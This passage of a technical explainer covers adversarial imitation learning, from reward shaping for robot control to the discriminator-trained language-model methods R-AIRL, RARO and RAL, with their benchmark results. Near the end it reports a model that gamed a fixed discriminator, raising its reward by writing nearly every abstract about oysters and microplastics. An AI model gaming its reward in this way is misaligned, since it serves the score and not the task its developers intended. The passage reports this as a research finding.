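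A more direct explanation is that a random reward pushes the policy in an arbitrary direction. This happens only once in the analysed method, because the reward player best-responds from the second round. A neural discriminator improves gradually, so its early errors can push the policy the wrong way for much longer. Practical learners also often start with an untrained value network, whereas the analysis assumes exact action values.

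One way to protect the clone is to penalise the policy for moving away from it. The algorithm in *Provable Benefits of Regularization* allows this because its reference policy can be a clone. Suppose a misleading reward gives the wrong button one point more than the correct one, and the strength of the penalty, τ, is 1. With the clone as the reference, the policy still presses the correct button 87% of the time, compared with 27% for a uniform reference.

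### A first reward taken from the clone

CoPT-AIL leaves the policy's cloned start alone and improves the first reward. It sets

f_1(s, a) = log π_1(a|s)

so that an action earns more if the clone thinks the expert is likely to take it. Cloning thus supplies both players' starting points.

The justification comes from reward shaping, which adds and subtracts a quantity Φ that depends only on the state:

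r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − Φ(s) + (expected value of Φ in the next state)

Over an episode, the Φ terms cancel except for the one at the start, which is the same for every policy. Shaping therefore leaves the difference between any two policies' total rewards unchanged, and the reward error contains only such differences. So the first reward only has to be close to some shaped version of r, not to r itself.

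Xu and colleagues assume that the expert maximises reward plus an entropy bonus, as in maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. For such an expert,

log π_E(a|s) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

where Q is the value of the action and V the value of the state, both including the bonus. Since Q(s, a) is the immediate reward plus the expected V of the next state, log π_E is exactly the true reward shaped with Φ = V. For example, if two buttons have values of 3 and 1, V is 3.13 and the log-probabilities are −0.13 and −2.13. They differ by 2 points, just as the values do.

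With this first reward, the reward error is at most on the order of

C|S||A|H² / (TN)

up to logarithmic factors, so it shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. C is the largest ratio, over all states, between how often the clone visits a state and how often the expert does. This is a serious restriction. The robot that sometimes takes the one-way door visits squares the expert never enters, which makes C infinite and the bound empty. Even with C equal to 1, the formula improves on the worst-case reward error of 2H/T only with about 34,000 demonstrations for the open grid described earlier.

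The reward can also be misleading away from the expert's route. Its maximum is zero, and any action the clone is confident about gets a reward close to that, even in the closed wing. Xu and colleagues argue that the log-probabilities remain accurate near the expert's states even if the clone drifts when it runs by itself, and that the later adversarial rounds can correct the remaining errors.

The experiments are more encouraging than the bound. On eight simulated control tasks with three runs each, CoPT-AIL learned at least as fast as the earlier methods, including FILTER and HyPE. On four of the tasks, it came close to the expert with far fewer interactions. Cloning only the policy learned about as fast as starting from scratch and made training unstable on two tasks, which supports the claim that the initial reward matters. But the comparison leaves out a version with a cloned reward and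 a random policy, so it doesn't show how much the cloned policy adds once the reward is good.

### What changes when the learner writes text

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Supervised fine-tuning on expert text is behavioural cloning with the logarithmic loss.

Jin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *AIRL-S*, define the state as the question plus the reasoning steps so far, and the action as the next step. The same definition works token by token. It changes several premises of the exploration argument:

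| Premise | On the tree | In text generation |
|---|---|---|
| The learner doesn't know where its actions lead | True | False, because each token is simply added to the text |
| Paths never merge | True | True, because different texts are different states |
| Reward comes only at the end | True | True if the discriminator scores only finished answers |
| The learner starts by acting at random | True | False, because pretraining already favours sensible text |
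| The policy player ignores the demonstrations | True | True of the three methods below |

A language model, unlike most robots, can also restart from an expert state without extra work, because it can continue any piece of text. But this requires demonstrations that contain the intermediate steps, and many datasets record only final answers.

The learner still has to search, even though it knows where each token leads. A discriminator can score any text but can't list the texts it would score highly, so the learner has to write candidates and have them scored. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 possible twenty-token texts, far more than any learner could test.

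Starting from a pretrained model makes the search manageable, much as starting from a clone does, but only for answers the model is already reasonably likely to produce. If a model answers a question correctly 2% of the time, it needs 50 attempts on average to get one right, and a batch of eight has a 15% chance of containing a correct answer. If the probability is one in a million, the learner's odds are about the same as those of the random robot on the tree.

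### Keeping the discriminator useful

Three recent methods apply adversarial training to language models. All three train the policy with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples a group of outputs for each prompt and makes those with above-average reward more likely. If every output in a group gets the same reward, the model learns nothing from that group.

R-AIRL, the method in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, uses demonstrations that include the expert's reasoning. It trains the discriminator for 250 steps before updating the policy, so the policy never trains on a completely random reward. The discriminator then takes three steps for each policy step and uses the 50 most recent batches. The cap on extreme rewards mentioned earlier made little difference in a separate test.

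R-AIRL labels the data differently from the usual game. The learner's output counts as a good example if its final answer matches the expert's, and as a bad one if it doesn't. Expert reasoning with deliberately inserted errors also counts as bad. This stops the discriminator from learning only to recognise the expert's style. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a model with 3 billion parameters scored 31% without the answer comparison and 56% with it. But when a problem has one right answer, comparing answers is almost the same as checking correctness, so R-AIRL's results are weak evidence for a reward based only on telling expert and learner apart.

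Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, introduced RARO, which needs only questions and expert answers. A single language model acts as both learner and discriminator. As the discriminator, it reasons about a pair of answers, then picks the one it judges to be the expert's or declares a tie. Without the tie option, a learner that had caught up with the expert would be rewarded at random. Half of the discriminator's training pairs come from a store of all past outputs, because the learner otherwise cycled through a fixed set of tricks.

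On a set of harder mathematics problems called DeepMath, the smallest RARO model scored 41.3%. Its accuracy fell to 35.4% without the store of past outputs, to 35.9% when the discriminator couldn't reason before judging, and to 38.6% without ties. Even with all these measures, the rewards oscillated in the poetry-writing task.

Reinforced adversarial learning (RAL) also uses only final answers, but it trains two separate models. In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026), the discriminator estimates the probability that a single answer comes from the expert data, and this probability is the reward. The researchers pause the discriminator's updates while its accuracy is too high, much as in the table-game experiment with GAIL, but force an update after a set number of skipped ones. For their hardest task, they also add past outputs to the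 discriminator's training data and compute rewards with a slowly updated copy of the discriminator.

### Gains over fine-tuning

The table compares percentage accuracy on some of the tasks. The last column gives the accuracy from the same kind of training with a reward for correct answers.

| Method and task | Fine-tuning | Adversarial training | Reward for correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-AIRL, GSM8K (Qwen2.5-7B) | 70.1 | 85.8 | 89.0 |
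| R-AIRL, MMLU-Pro (Llama3.1-8B) | 47.2 | 43.3 | 48.4 |
| RARO, Countdown (1.5B) | 40.7 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| RARO, DeepMath (7B) | 42.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |
| RAL, four-digit multiplication | 0.5 | 94.9 | 93.8 |
| RAL, Countdown-Code | 44.9 | 87.8 | 85.8 |
| RAL, chemical formulas | 94.5 | 81.6 | 67.9 |

MMLU-Pro is a set of difficult multiple-choice questions from many fields. In Countdown, the model combines given numbers to reach a target, and in Countdown-Code it writes the solution into a program. In the chemistry task, the model has to work out a molecule's formula from its structure, written as a string of characters.

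These gains are consistent with Foster and colleagues' guarantee, which requires a policy class that can reproduce the expert. That condition may not hold here, because the demonstrations for RARO and RAL leave out the reasoning. A model fine-tuned only on final products, for example, has to multiply two four-digit numbers without any intermediate work, which it may be unable to do. Adversarial training lets the model reason freely and scores only the answer.

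R-AIRL provides a fairer comparison because its fine-tuning baseline also uses the expert's reasoning. R-AIRL beat fine-tuning in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset, but only if one picks the best of three reward types for each. Its main results omit the models' scores before training. Fine-tuning can lower a capable model's score, so some of R-AIRL's advantage may come from avoiding that drop.

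For open-ended writing, the evidence comes from judges. GPT-5 preferred RARO's poems to the expert's in 25.0% of comparisons, against 5.9% for the fine-tuned model's. Bou and colleagues trained a model to write abstracts for research grants from the title alone. Human scientists shown one real and one generated abstract mistook the real one for the generated one 55% of the time (chance is 50%), but the rate was already 44% before adversarial training. Five language models used as judges were fooled less often, with an average rate of at most 4% before adversarial training and 35% after.

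### Whether search or the discriminator sets the limit

Comparing adversarial training with training on a correctness reward helps to separate the effect of the discriminator from that of exploration. Both methods start from the same model and find good answers by the same kind of sampling, so better results with the correctness reward suggest that the discriminator is the problem. The correctness reward leads by only 3.3 points on Countdown, but by 8.7 points on DeepMath for the largest model. Adversarial training also took more steps on Countdown, which Cai and colleagues attribute to the discriminator having to learn its own task first.

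RAL's tests of discriminator size are more direct, because they use the same generating model throughout. On Countdown-Code, accuracy was 71.8% with a discriminator of 1.7 billion parameters and 87.8% with one of 32 billion. With smaller discriminators, the model stopped improving or got worse. Bou and colleagues trained with RAL for longer than with the correctness reward, so RAL's small leads may come partly from the extra training.

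The discriminator also has to keep learning. When Bou and colleagues rewarded a model for writing biomedical abstracts that fooled a fixed language-model discriminator, the reward rose steadily, but 125 of the last 128 abstracts were about microplastics in Pacific oysters. When the discriminator trained alongside the model, the abstracts stayed varied and nearly all were biomedical. A changing reward causes much of the instability in control tasks, but it helped here because tricks that had worked before stopped producing high rewards.

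More frequent feedback may not help if it is inaccurate. Partial credit made the search on the tree easy. R-AIRL can likewise score every token, but doing so lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on GSM8K from 85.8% to 38.4%. The researchers attribute the drop to the discriminator misjudging individual tokens, which adds noise to the reward.

Exploration still matters where correct answers are rare. The model started with lower accuracy on the chemistry task than on RAL's other tests of correctness, so more groups of answers contained no correct one, and a plain correctness reward gave the model nothing to learn from in those groups. Bou and colleagues suggest that RAL did better there because its discriminator can rate one wrong answer above another. Fine-tuning on the expert's answers did better still, at 94.5% against RAL's 81.6%. All three methods began from general-purpose models rather than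 fine-tuned copies of the expert, so their results don't show whether a language model would keep the early advantage of cloning once adversarial training began.
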